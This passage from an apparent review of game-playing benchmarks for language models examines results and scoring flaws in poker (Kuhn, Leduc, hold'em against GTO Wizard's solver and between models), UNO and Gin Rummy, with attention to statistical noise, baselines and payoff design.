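An average close to the right frequency can also result from the order in which the prompt lists the options. When both options had the same prize, Gemma 4 chose the first one listed in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Foster had listed each option first half the time, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time, even though its choice was predictable from the prompt. A poker test that shuffles its list of legal actions could produce a convincing bluffing rate in the same way.

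A random-number tool helped a great deal. With it, the three commercial models chose the less likely option 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960; perfect randomising would give about 166. But a model has to choose to use the tool. In the matching game, Haiku and Luna used it on most turns, and Foster found no clear profit for an opponent who had studied their play. Against the other four models, such an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal.

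*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates deciding to randomise from producing random choices. The five models it covers varied in how readily they chose to randomise. Even the strong ones stopped randomising against weaker opponents and exploited predictable patterns instead. That can be good play, so a test of bluffing frequencies should specify the opponent.

### Measuring play at each decision

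Kingston, Singh and Blair's *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) examined individual decisions by three models (12 to 14 billion parameters) in five games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc. The researchers ran 10,000 hands for each combination of model, game and opponent, at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely reply. One check tested whether a model's action ever changed with its card or the betting when its seat and legal actions stayed the same.

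Mistral-Nemo's action never changed with its cards in Leduc, and neither did OLMo-2's in Kuhn poker. Qwen2.5-14B responded to the situation in Kuhn poker and mostly did so in Leduc. A model that bets jacks and kings alike will sometimes appear to bluff without having chosen to. These results depended heavily on the prompt. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral-Nemo ignored its cards in Kuhn poker, while OLMo-2 mostly responded to them.

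To assess randomisation, Kingston and colleagues scored each action by how much value it lost against equilibrium play, relative to a random player's actions. Like a match against a solver, this measure detects mistakes that lose value but can miss that a player never bluffs.

Measuring exploitability would reveal the missing bluffs, and it is easy to do in Kuhn poker, which has only 12 information sets. A researcher can measure how often the model takes each action at each information set and then calculate the best reply. Murgoci and colleagues did this for a set of simple hand-written players. A player that folds to every bet loses one chip per hand to the best reply, but only 0.14 chips to an equilibrium strategy.

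Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, estimate the exploitability of two small language models in Kuhn poker from games against a fixed pool of opponents. Before training, the opponents' average advantage was 0.21 over Gemma 4 E4B and 0.71 over Qwen 3.5-4B. Training brought both figures to zero, though Qwen's later rose to 0.85. A zero means only that the pool gained no advantage, so a model could still have weaknesses that no opponent in the pool exploits. The results table is also inconsistent, because the combined safety score should be the payoff minus 1.5 times the exploitability estimate, yet Gemma's score is −0.93 at a stage where its payoff and exploitability estimate are both zero.

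### Chip results against four programs

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports the chips won and analyzes the models' reasoning. Eight models each played 100 games against each program, with 50 deals played from both seats and blinds of one and two chips. In limit Texas Hold'em, DeepCFR, which uses neural networks to approximate CFR in larger games, replaced CFR+. The table shows each model's total chips.

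| Model | Leduc: NFSP | Leduc: DQN | Leduc: DMC | Leduc: CFR+ | Limit hold'em: DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −143.5 | −161 | −124 | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93 | −73 | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen3-8B | −72 | −75 | −75 | −54 | −73.5 |
| Llama3-8B | −77.5 | −108.5 | −90 | −71 | −206.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −18 | −25 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 | −205 |
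| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 | −117 |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-4.1-mini's Leduc results to GPT-4o. The table here follows the paper's own results table.)

Folding every hand would lose at most 150 chips over 100 games. Qwen2.5-3B lost about that much in Leduc, and four of the eight models lost more than that to DeepCFR. The four larger models did much better in Leduc, losing between 8 and 25 chips to CFR+. If the standard deviation over 100 games of Leduc is 30 chips, as assumed earlier, luck could explain those losses and most of the differences among the four models, but not the small models' larger losses.

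All eight models date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the table is poor evidence about what language models can do now. It also doesn't show how often the models bluffed, and a model could lose 50 chips by bluffing too much, by never bluffing, or by misjudging its hand.

In the reasoning analysis, models showed three flaws: they relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o, for instance, judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B decided that folding a ten and a three was best, then raised. An opponent might have taken the raise for a bluff, but nothing in the model's reasoning supported it.

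GPT-4.1-mini then scored 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 (worst) to 2 (best) on whether the reasoning was principled, whether it was factually accurate, and whether the model's actions followed from it. In Leduc, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53 respectively, while o4-mini, the strongest model overall, scored 1.80, 1.56 and 1.85. Every model did fairly well on consistency, so by these scores the gap between reasoning and action was the smallest of the three problems for most models. Small differences mean little with 20 samples per model, and GPT-4.1-mini also scored its own reasoning.

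Kingston and colleagues measured consistency without a judge. They asked each model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces and calculated which actions were best if that belief was right. Counting only the games in which the model usually responded to the situation, Qwen2.5-14B chose one of these actions 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral-Nemo 17 points more often, while OLMo-2 was 4 points below chance. Only the question about beliefs assumed an opponent who could not be exploited, which may explain some of the mismatches.

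### ToolPoker

The same researchers first tried to fix these flaws through training alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and then rewarded it for actions that a CFR solver favoured. Its average Leduc loss against the four programs fell from 73 to 40.5 chips. Its reasoning followed poker theory much more closely, but its factual accuracy improved only from 0.86 to 1.06.

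Their second system, ToolPoker, lets the same model call a solver during the hand. A single request returns the solver's recommended action, the chance of winning and the likely ranges. The researchers trained the model on examples of such requests, then rewarded it for matching the solver's action, using the right format and calling the tool successfully. In Leduc, ToolPoker won 11.5 chips from NFSP, 18 from DQN and 1 from DMC, and lost 3 to CFR+. In limit hold'em, it won more than 60 each from NFSP, DQN and DMC, and lost 5 to DeepCFR.

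These results mainly measure how reliably the model calls the solver and copies its answer. When ToolPoker plays against CFR+, the match is close to one solver playing another, so we should expect a result near zero if the calls work. The judge's near-perfect scores for factual accuracy also reflect the solver, which supplies the numbers. ToolPoker is useful for anyone who wants a program that plays well and explains its moves, but these results are not evidence that the model can work out when to bluff.

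If the solver picks an action at random from the equilibrium mix, a model that copies it will bluff at the right rate without understanding why. If the solver returns only the probabilities, the model still has to pick an action at random, and Foster's results suggest it would need a second tool for that.

### What beating a random player shows

Wang and colleagues had models play 1,000 hands of Leduc zero-shot against a player that chose legal actions at random. The table gives the models' average winnings per hand in big blinds, each worth two chips. It also gives averages for two simple strategies that ignore the cards, calculated from RLCard's written rules.

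| Player | Big blinds per hand |
|---|---|
| *Always raise if possible, otherwise call (calculated)* | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| GLM-4-plus | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.62 |
| *Always check or call (calculated)* | 0.58 |
| GLM4-9B | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 |
| GLM-4-air | −0.12 |

The two calculations are simple because neither player's actions depend on the cards, so wins and losses at showdown cancel out on average. All the profit comes from the random player's folds. That player folds a third of the time when it has three options, even when it could check. A player who always checks or calls wins an average of 1 chip if the random player acts first and 4/3 chips if the random player acts second, for an overall average of 7/6 chips, or 0.58 big blinds. A player who always raises wins twice as much because the random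 player has put more chips into the pot by the time it folds.

Constant raising scores close to the 1.24 that models reached after training on Leduc, and none of the untrained models matched it. A positive score therefore does not show that a model took its card into account, let alone that it bluffed well. The random player folds kings as often as jacks and ignores the model's bets. It cannot exploit a model that bluffs too often, and a model's bluffs do not make it more likely to call when the model holds a king.

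Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that some models did ignore their cards. They trained 15 models on a single game other than poker, such as UNO or Dou Dizhu, and tested them on Leduc. Twelve of the 15 scored exactly 0.637. These 12 most likely made the same choices on the same deals. Always checking or calling would be consistent with that score, since the strategy's score over 1,000 hands has a standard error of about 0.06.

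In Murgoci and colleagues' version of Leduc, an equilibrium strategy won 0.66 per hand from a random player, while the best reply would have won 2.38. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are in chips or big blinds.) A model that learned to bluff at the correct rate could therefore score lower on this test than one that raised every hand.

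## No-limit Texas Hold'em against a solver and between models

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard, a poker training company, published results from matches of full-size heads-up no-limit hold'em between language models and the company's solver, GTO Wizard AI. ("GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play.) The solver learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. It works out its strategy during the hand, so it can respond to a bet of any size.

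### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Each model played 5,000 hands and started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt included the cards, the betting so far, the size of the pot, and the smallest and largest raise allowed. The model had no calculator or other tools. The prompt covered only the current hand, so the model could not look for patterns in the solver's play across hands.

The table gives luck-adjusted results, calculated with AIVAT. The players in italics are simple programs.

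| Player | bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
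| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| *Always fold* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Always check or call* | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| *Random actions* | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| *Always bet everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 |

Folding every hand is a useful baseline because it takes no skill. In heads-up play, a player posts half a big blind in one hand and a full big blind in the next, so a player who always folds loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The folding program lost less than that, probably because the solver sometimes folded first.

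OpenAI's best result improved from −136.2 to −16.0 in two years and nine months. Much of that improvement seems to come from reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning and 17.8 with it, a gap of about five standard errors. Playing the 5,000 hands cost $1,041 for GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting and $288 one setting lower, but the two results were too close to tell apart. The top five entries are also too close to rank.

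The table has no human players. Strong professionals typically win 5 bb/100 against other people, but that rate does not measure how much they would lose to this solver.

### Is GPT-5.3 as good as Slumbot?

Slumbot, a program by Eric Jackson, won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat it by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. GPT-5.3 lost to the same system by 16.0 bb/100, so a general-purpose model may appear to have caught up with a former champion program.

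The two results came from different versions of the solver and very different numbers of hands. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* has a column for the solver's version, which suggests that the company keeps updating the solver. A stronger version would win more from the same player, so the comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.3. Chance could also explain the gap of 3.4 between the two losses. Provost and colleagues give the Slumbot result as 19.4 ± 4.1. If 4.1 is one standard error, the gap has a standard error of 5.1.

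Even if the figures were exact, similar losses to the same opponent would not show that Slumbot and GPT-5.3 are equally strong. Slumbot's strategy is computed in advance for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes, so an opponent may be able to exploit it by betting amounts that the simplified game leaves out. GPT-5.3 has no such restriction, but its play is predictable. Another player could easily do well against one and badly against the other.

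Direct matches would be better evidence, but they need many hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) describes matches of only 100 hands between language models and Slumbot. The standard deviation is about 13 big blinds a hand, so the average over 100 hands has a standard error of 1.3. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B won an average of 1.5 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. When the harness could not find an action in a model's reply, it checked or called on the model's behalf, which happened for 79 of Qwen3-4B's 258 replies.

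### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues use *expected-value mistake* for an action that loses chips even against perfect play, and *frequency mistake* for a sound action chosen too often or too rarely.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds after the last card, and a player can bet 10 more. The player has either a strong hand that is sure to win or a missed draw that is sure to lose. The opponent would risk 10 to win 20, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. In equilibrium, the opponent calls half the time. The player's average winnings from this point are then:

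- strong hand, bet: ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15
- strong hand, check: 10
- missed draw, bet: ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0
- missed draw, check: 0

Checking the strong hand is an expected-value mistake that costs 5 big blinds. Never bluffing with the missed draw is a frequency mistake, which costs nothing as long as the opponent calls half the time. But an opponent who noticed that the player never bluffs would fold to every bet, and the strong hand would win only 10 big blinds.

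The same holds throughout the game. An equilibrium player mixes two actions only when both have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent, so changing the mix does not change the expected result. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt, so it does not exploit a wrong mix. Apart from any remaining luck, all the losses in the table therefore come from choosing actions with lower expected value.

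Provost and colleagues compared the models' first decisions with the solver's to look for frequency mistakes. When GPT-5.3 acted first, it did not raise or fold its starting hands in the right proportions. When it faced a raise from the solver in the big blind, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. A human opponent could soon learn to fold most hands to its re-raises and to rule out the best hands when it called. The models also mixed their actions much less than the solver did.

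Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, but they did not measure this. Their prompt may also have encouraged predictable play, because it instructs the model to maximise its expected value against a solver that tries to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Varying its actions gains a model nothing against such an opponent, so a model that always picks the action it estimates to be best is following its instructions. A fairer test of whether models can balance their play would include a warning that the opponent will study their past hands.

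Some expected-value mistakes begin with misread cards. GPT-5.3 confused suits in about 2% of hands, but this can explain only a small part of its losses. To account for all 16 bb/100, the confusion would have to lose it an average of 8 big blinds per misread hand, and two cards of the same suit are worth only slightly more than the same ranks in different suits. Other models made larger errors. Claude Opus 4.5 reported a pair of kings among the community cards when there was only one king, and GPT-4 announced five of a kind after seeing three fives among the community cards.

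### Scoring single decisions

An older way to use a solver is to compare a model's answers with the solver's in separate situations. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, January 2025) contains 11,000 solved situations from before and after the flop. The model makes one decision per situation, and the luck of the deal cannot affect its score.

Provost and colleagues object that these are hand-picked situations from human play and do not cover everything that can happen in a game. A model also never has to continue from a bad position that its own mistake created. Scoring is also difficult. If the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, a test that accepts only the more common action marks a sound check as wrong. If the score is the share of answers that match, a mistake that costs a tenth of a big blind counts as much as one that costs 200 big blinds.

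### What written guidance adds

GTO Wizard advertises a live leaderboard and states that no language model has beaten its solver, but the page still showed no scores in June 2026. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports newer results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 against the same solver, with and without guidance written by experienced poker players.

Before each decision, a program describes the community cards, assigns the player's hand to one of 23 classes and matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns. It then adds only the relevant advice to the prompt. Before the flop, this is a table that shows how often to raise, call or fold with each hand. After the flop, the program also gives the hand an attack budget and a defence budget, which limit how much betting it can support:

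remaining budget = starting budget for this hand and board − total weight of the bets so far

A player whose pair uses the highest community card can usually bet in two of the three rounds after the flop and call in all three, while a player whose pair uses a middle card can call in only one or two. A bet that is large relative to the pot uses up more of this budget. The program uses the budgets to list a few reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

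The table gives the results in bb/100, with one standard error. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt comes from Provost and colleagues.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| *Guidance alone, no language model* | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

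The last row shows a program that always took the first action on the list. It lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did on its own. GPT-5.5 with the guidance did better than either by 7.5 bb/100, which is more than two standard errors in both comparisons, so the model probably improved on the rules. The Claude models with guidance lost about 5 bb/100 less than the program, but luck could explain a difference of that size.

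Li, Wang and Huang suggest that language models know the concepts of poker but often apply the wrong one to a particular decision. Their experiment can't isolate that problem, because the guidance does several things at once. It classifies the hand, which should prevent many misreadings. It also removes poor actions from the list and includes frequencies that the researchers based on their knowledge of equilibrium play. The paper's full title describes expert-level poker "without Training or Solvers", but this only means that the system does not consult a solver during play.

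They also find it paradoxical that GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.3 with an ordinary prompt. The gap is 1.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 4.8, so it may be due to chance.

Of the models tested without guidance, GPT-5.5 had the best result at −13.2, though this is not clearly better than GPT-5.3's −16.0. Plomecka and colleagues later rated GPT-6 Astra slightly above GPT-5.5, so the best current models might lose less to the solver.

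### Heads-up matches between models

In February 2026, Game Arena held a three-day heads-up tournament for the top eight models on its poker leaderboard. Kelly announced that professional players, including Doug Polk and Liv Boeree, would commentate. A knockout is a poor way to find the best model because one unlucky match can eliminate it. When the platform launched with chess, Google called the knockout matches an exhibition and kept them separate from the rankings.

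*Game Arena* (2026) gives poker results for ten models. GPT-5.2 came first, clearly ahead of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in the middle, winning 42% and 40% of the time against GPT-5.2, and 48% and 50% against OpenAI's older o3. Four models lost chips overall: DeepSeek V3.2 (−10.1 bb/100), Gemini 3 Pro (−15.2), Grok 4.1 Fast (−19.2) and GPT-5 mini (−94.9). At the time, Gemini 3 Pro led the platform's leaderboards for both chess and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion.

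GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. If all pairs played equally many hands, the ten win rates must add up to zero. The four losing models lost a total of 139.4 bb/100, so the other six won that much between them, and GPT-5 mini's losses made up about two-thirds of it. Playing against GPT-5 mini raised the other nine models' overall win rates by an average of 10.5 bb/100 (94.9 ÷ 9), which is enough to turn a small overall loss into a win.

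### Seventeen models at ten-seat tables

Other tests put many models at one table. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day cash game among nine models. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write programs that played in their place. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) covers 17 models and 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Each game lasted 100 hands. Players started with 100 big blinds, kept their chips between hands and could not buy more after losing them all. The models could use earlier hands to learn about their opponents, and their prompts sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens.

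Vals AI tried to limit the effect of luck by having the first ten models play ten sets of deals, each with ten seating plans, for a total of 10,000 hands. Models that joined later played at least 50 games each. Even so, when the same models played from the same seats with five different sets of deals, their final chip counts varied widely.

The ratings come from Microsoft's TrueSkill system, which represents each player's skill with an average and an uncertainty and updates both based on the order in which players finish. Vals AI scaled the ratings so that a new model starts at 1,000. GPT-5.2 led with 1,131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 1,090.3. With TrueSkill's usual settings, a 41.5-point lead means GPT-5.2 should finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games.

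Models with very different styles did well. GPT-5.2 played a fairly large share of its hands and bet steadily, while Gemini 3 Flash, in third place, played few hands and bet less often. Llama 4 Maverick did badly by playing many hands, rarely betting, and often folding after putting chips in.

Vals AI also compared how models played the same pair of aces. The results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a win of 467. The model that won 467 started with 209 chips and called a raise to 120. That left it with 89, but it calculated 149 in its reasoning. It then bet 150 on the flop, calculating that it would have 59 left. Judging the hand by its result alone would miss this error, and Vals AI praised the hand as "excellent value extraction".

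### Poker Arena's nine-part profile

In Poker Arena, Singla and colleagues tried to measure more than chips won. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Each player started with $1,000, and the big blind rose from $10 to $100, so a $1,000 stack went from being worth 100 big blinds to 10.

Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 overall and finished first in 14 of the 50 tournaments. Grok 4 was second with $3,705, and Kimi K2 lost $12,558. Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss were clearly different from zero.

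Singla and colleagues also gave each model nine scores from 0 to 1, for bet sizing, bluffing, opponent reading, composure after bad luck, adaptability, prediction, mixing of actions, factual accuracy and awareness of position. Grok 4 had the highest average, 0.614, and Claude came fifth with 0.575. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that ranking models by a single number misjudges them. It could equally mean that the nine scores miss much of what wins chips. Several of them measure something narrower than their names suggest:

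- **Bet sizing** compares how often a model makes bets of different sizes with reference frequencies from solvers. A model could match these frequencies perfectly while betting with the wrong hands.
- **Mixing** measures how varied a model's actions are in the same betting round and position. A model that always raises with aces and always folds a seven and a two will appear varied, although anyone who saw its cards could predict its action.
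- **Bluffing** gives Grok the highest score of the seven models, 0.83, on the basis of only six bluffs. Singla and colleagues themselves require at least 20 for full confidence. One component, worth 15% of the score, compares how often a model calls with weak hands to how often it bluffs, so a model can raise its score by bluffing less.

The same researchers tested memory by having Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi play ten pairs of sessions. The model began one session of each pair with notes from an earlier tournament and the other without them. The notes raised GPT's average result by $115 a session and lowered Kimi's by $109 and Claude's by $43. None of these changes was statistically significant. GPT's would have needed to be about $150 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test does not show that memory helps some models and harms others.

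### Why the winners differ

Four models played both in Poker Arena and against GTO Wizard's solver.

| Model | Against the solver (bb/100) | Poker Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | −$1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | +$15,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −$2,095 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +$3,705 |

Grok did about as badly against the solver as a player that always folds, yet it came second among the models. Luck is one possible reason. Grok's average gain in Poker Arena was $74 a tournament with a standard error of about $64, so its true average could be zero or less.

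The two types of match also reward different skills. A match against the solver measures how few chips a model loses through its own mistakes. At a table of language models, a player can also profit from other players' mistakes. In Poker Arena, Kimi's losses equalled 65% of Claude and Grok's combined winnings. An aggressive style can work well against models that fold too often, but the solver calls often enough to make the same bluffs unprofitable.

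Caution is more useful at a table with more players. A player who always folds loses 1.5 big blinds every ten hands at a ten-seat table, or 15 bb/100, compared with up to 75 bb/100 in heads-up play. In Vals AI's test, that player would finish a 100-hand game with about 85 of the original 100 big blinds, ahead of everyone who had lost all their chips. TrueSkill ratings depend only on finishing order, so a cautious model can earn a good rating without winning much. The same model would lose a blind nearly every time it folded in heads-up play, and would have to play many more weak hands to avoid this.

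With stacks of 200 big blinds, players can make several large bets in one hand, and a mistake in an early betting round can lead to large losses later. In the last five hands of a Poker Arena tournament, a player with $1,000 has only ten big blinds, so one raise and one call may put all of that player's chips in the pot. The main decision is then whether the starting hand is good enough to play, and a model has fewer chances to lose chips in later betting rounds.

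## UNO, Gin Rummy and Mahjong

UNO, Gin Rummy and Mahjong have no betting rounds, so a player can't win by making an opponent fold. Most decisions are about which cards or tiles to keep. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested nine models zero-shot on all three games. The models played against a random player in UNO and Gin Rummy, and against three copies of Mortal in Mahjong. These models are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The table converts the published UNO and Mahjong rewards into win rates and average placements.

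| Model | UNO: games won | Gin Rummy: average payoff | Mahjong: average placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | +0.405 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% | −0.176 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | +0.228 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4% | +0.147 | 3.85 |
| GLM-4-plus | 51.0% | −0.344 | 4.00 |
| GLM-4-air | 46.6% | −0.415 | 3.90 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 56.0% | −0.463 | 3.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | −0.530 | 3.96 |
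| GLM4-9B | 50.0% | −0.362 | 3.92 |

### UNO: which card to keep

Suppose the top discard in UNO is a blue four and a player has two cards left, a blue nine and a wild card. Either card is legal. If the player uses the wild card first and names blue, they can win next turn only if the opponent leaves a blue card or a nine on top. If they use the nine first, they can win next turn by playing the wild card on anything. The player should therefore keep the wild card, and can see this without thinking about the opponent's hand.

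Choosing a colour can require more thought. Suppose the top discard is a green six and the player holds a wild card, a red two and a blue eight. Only the wild card is playable, and the player wants to name red or blue. The opponent has one card left. From the list of played cards, the player works out that 50 cards are unseen: 16 blue, 10 red, 4 wild and 20 green or yellow. If the player names blue, the opponent can go out with any of 20 cards, a 40% chance. Red is safer by this count, because only 14 cards would let the opponent go out, a 28% chance.

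The history of play reverses this, because on the turn before last the opponent could not match a blue four, drew a card and kept it. Under the rules in Wang and colleagues' prompt, a player must play a drawn card if it is playable, so neither of the two cards the opponent then held was blue, wild or a four. The opponent has since played one of them, the green six, and still holds the other. If two of the unseen red, green and yellow cards are fours, one of them red, there are 28 possibilities for the remaining card, 9 of them red. Naming red therefore gives the opponent a 32% chance of going out at once, while naming blue gives no chance.

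UNO therefore tests planning a few turns ahead, counting cards and drawing conclusions from what an opponent failed to play. The results say little about whether models did any of this. RLCard pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so

win rate = (1 + average reward) ÷ 2

GPT-4o's reward of 0.072 means it won 268 of its 500 games. With that many games, the standard error is about 0.045 for the reward and 2.2 percentage points for the win rate. The difference between two models is statistically significant at the 5% level only if their win rates are about 6 percentage points apart, and 27 of the 36 pairs in the table are closer than that. Only four models, GPT-4o-mini, the two DeepSeek models and Llama, did clearly better than the random player. The results in this column are not good evidence that GPT-4o-mini plays UNO better than GPT-4o, or that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model plays it as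 well as DeepSeek-V3.

More games would reduce the error, but there may not be much skill to measure. The filtered training data suggested that a player probably has no choice on about 60% of turns. Programs trained on UNO don't beat a random player by much. The best of Wang and colleagues' trained language models won about 63% of its games, and *UNO Card Game with Reinforcement Learning*, a hobby project, reports win rates of just over 60% for its programs. When Zha and colleagues had DQN and NFSP play 10,000 games of UNO against each other, DQN won 52% of them. In Leduc, the same two methods differed by more than one big blind per hand.

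If most competent players win between 55% and 63% of games against a random opponent, a test needs many games to rank them. To distinguish a 57% player from a 60% player four times out of five, each would have to play more than 4,000 games. Nobody has shown that 63% is close to the limit, though, and a model that made every available inference might do better. A harness could test for such inferences more efficiently by giving models selected positions like the one above, where the history changes the answer, and counting how often they name the right colour.

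### Gin Rummy: whether to knock

Suppose a player holds a run of four hearts, a set of three nines, and an ace, a two and a three of different suits. The last three cards are 6 points of deadwood, so the player may knock. If the opponent still has 20 points of deadwood after adding loose cards to the player's melds, the player scores 14. If the opponent has only 4, the opponent undercuts the player and scores 27, which is the 2-point difference plus the 25-point bonus. If these are the only two possible outcomes, knocking has a positive expected score as long as the chance of an undercut is below 14 ÷ 41, or 34%.

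To estimate that chance, the player must consider how many turns the opponent has had, which discards the opponent picked up and which cards would fit the player's own melds. The player must also decide whether to hold out for gin, a hand with no deadwood. Gin earns a bonus, usually 20 or 25 points, on top of the opponent's deadwood, and the opponent cannot undercut it. But each extra turn gives the opponent a chance to improve or to end the hand first. *Modeling Expert Knowledge in a Heuristic-Based Gin Rummy Agent* (2021) summarises the conventional advice, which is to knock as soon as possible. The game also tests arranging cards into melds and choosing discards that don't help the opponent.

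#### RLCard's payoffs

The right decision also depends on how the test scores the hand. RLCard replaces the ordinary points with a score of 1 for gin and 0.2 for a knock, and the other player loses 0.01 for each point of their own deadwood. If the stock runs down to two cards, the hand is dead and both players lose points for their deadwood at the same rate.

Let *p* be the chance that the player in the example reaches gin before the opponent ends the hand. If the player would otherwise lose with a deadwood of 6, waiting is better than knocking under RLCard's payoffs when

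*p* − 0.06 × (1 − *p*) > 0.2

which means when *p* is above about 25%. The table compares this with two other ways of scoring the same hand. It assumes that the opponent has 20 points of deadwood, so there is no risk of an undercut, and that a player who waits and fails loses an average of 10 ordinary points.

| Scoring | Knock now | Reach gin | Fail to reach gin | Wait if the chance of gin is above |
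|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCard payoffs | 0.2 | 1 | −0.06 | 25% |
| Ordinary points | 14 | 45 | −10 | 44% |
| Games won | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

PettingZoo adapts the same game but gives a reward of 0.5 for a knock, which would raise the first threshold to 53%. Its code also gives this reward without checking for an undercut, so knocking carries none of the risk it has in a real game. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

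The opponent matters just as much. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) describes a rule-based Gin Rummy program that normally knocks as soon as it can. When changed to wait for gin, it reached gin in 96% of 600 games against a random player. Under RLCard's payoffs, that would be worth about 0.96 a game, compared with about 0.2 for knocking every time, so the best way to score well in Wang and colleagues' test is to wait for gin instead of knocking.

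GPT-4o seems to have done this at least some of the time. No result other than gin scores more than 0.2, so an average of 0.405 over 100 games requires at least 26 gins. The language models that Wang and colleagues trained on the play of a rule-based program scored about 0.19, close to what a player would get by knocking in every game. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't show that it played better, because it may just have waited longer against an opponent that rarely threatened to end the hand.

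The negative scores come from hands that a model failed to finish. Qwen2.5-7B averaged −0.530, which corresponds to an average of at least 53 points of deadwood. Ten random cards are worth about 65 points on average before any melds, so the model had barely improved the hand it was dealt.

#### Early knocking against stronger opponents

Kelidari and colleagues also tested the two versions of their rule-based program against a stronger opponent, the best of their earlier programs trained through self-play. The version that knocked early won 70% of games, while the one that held out for gin won 15%. In its normal form, the rule-based program won 70% to 99% of games against every program they trained, and it reached gin in less than 2% of them.

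The experiment counted every win equally, so its design favours early knocking. RLCard's payoffs, 1 for a gin and 0.2 for a knock, would narrow the gap a great deal. If all the patient version's wins were gins, it would earn 0.15 a game and the early knocker 0.14 (0.70 × 0.2), before subtracting losses. The patient version lost far more often, so it would still probably come out behind. The opponents were also small neural networks, and a stronger player might punish early knocks more often.

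The rule-based program ignores the opponent's hand. It finds the best arrangement of its own cards, takes the top discard only if this lowers its deadwood, and discards the card that leaves the least deadwood. A language model could follow the same rules and win many games of Gin Rummy without estimating what the hidden cards are.

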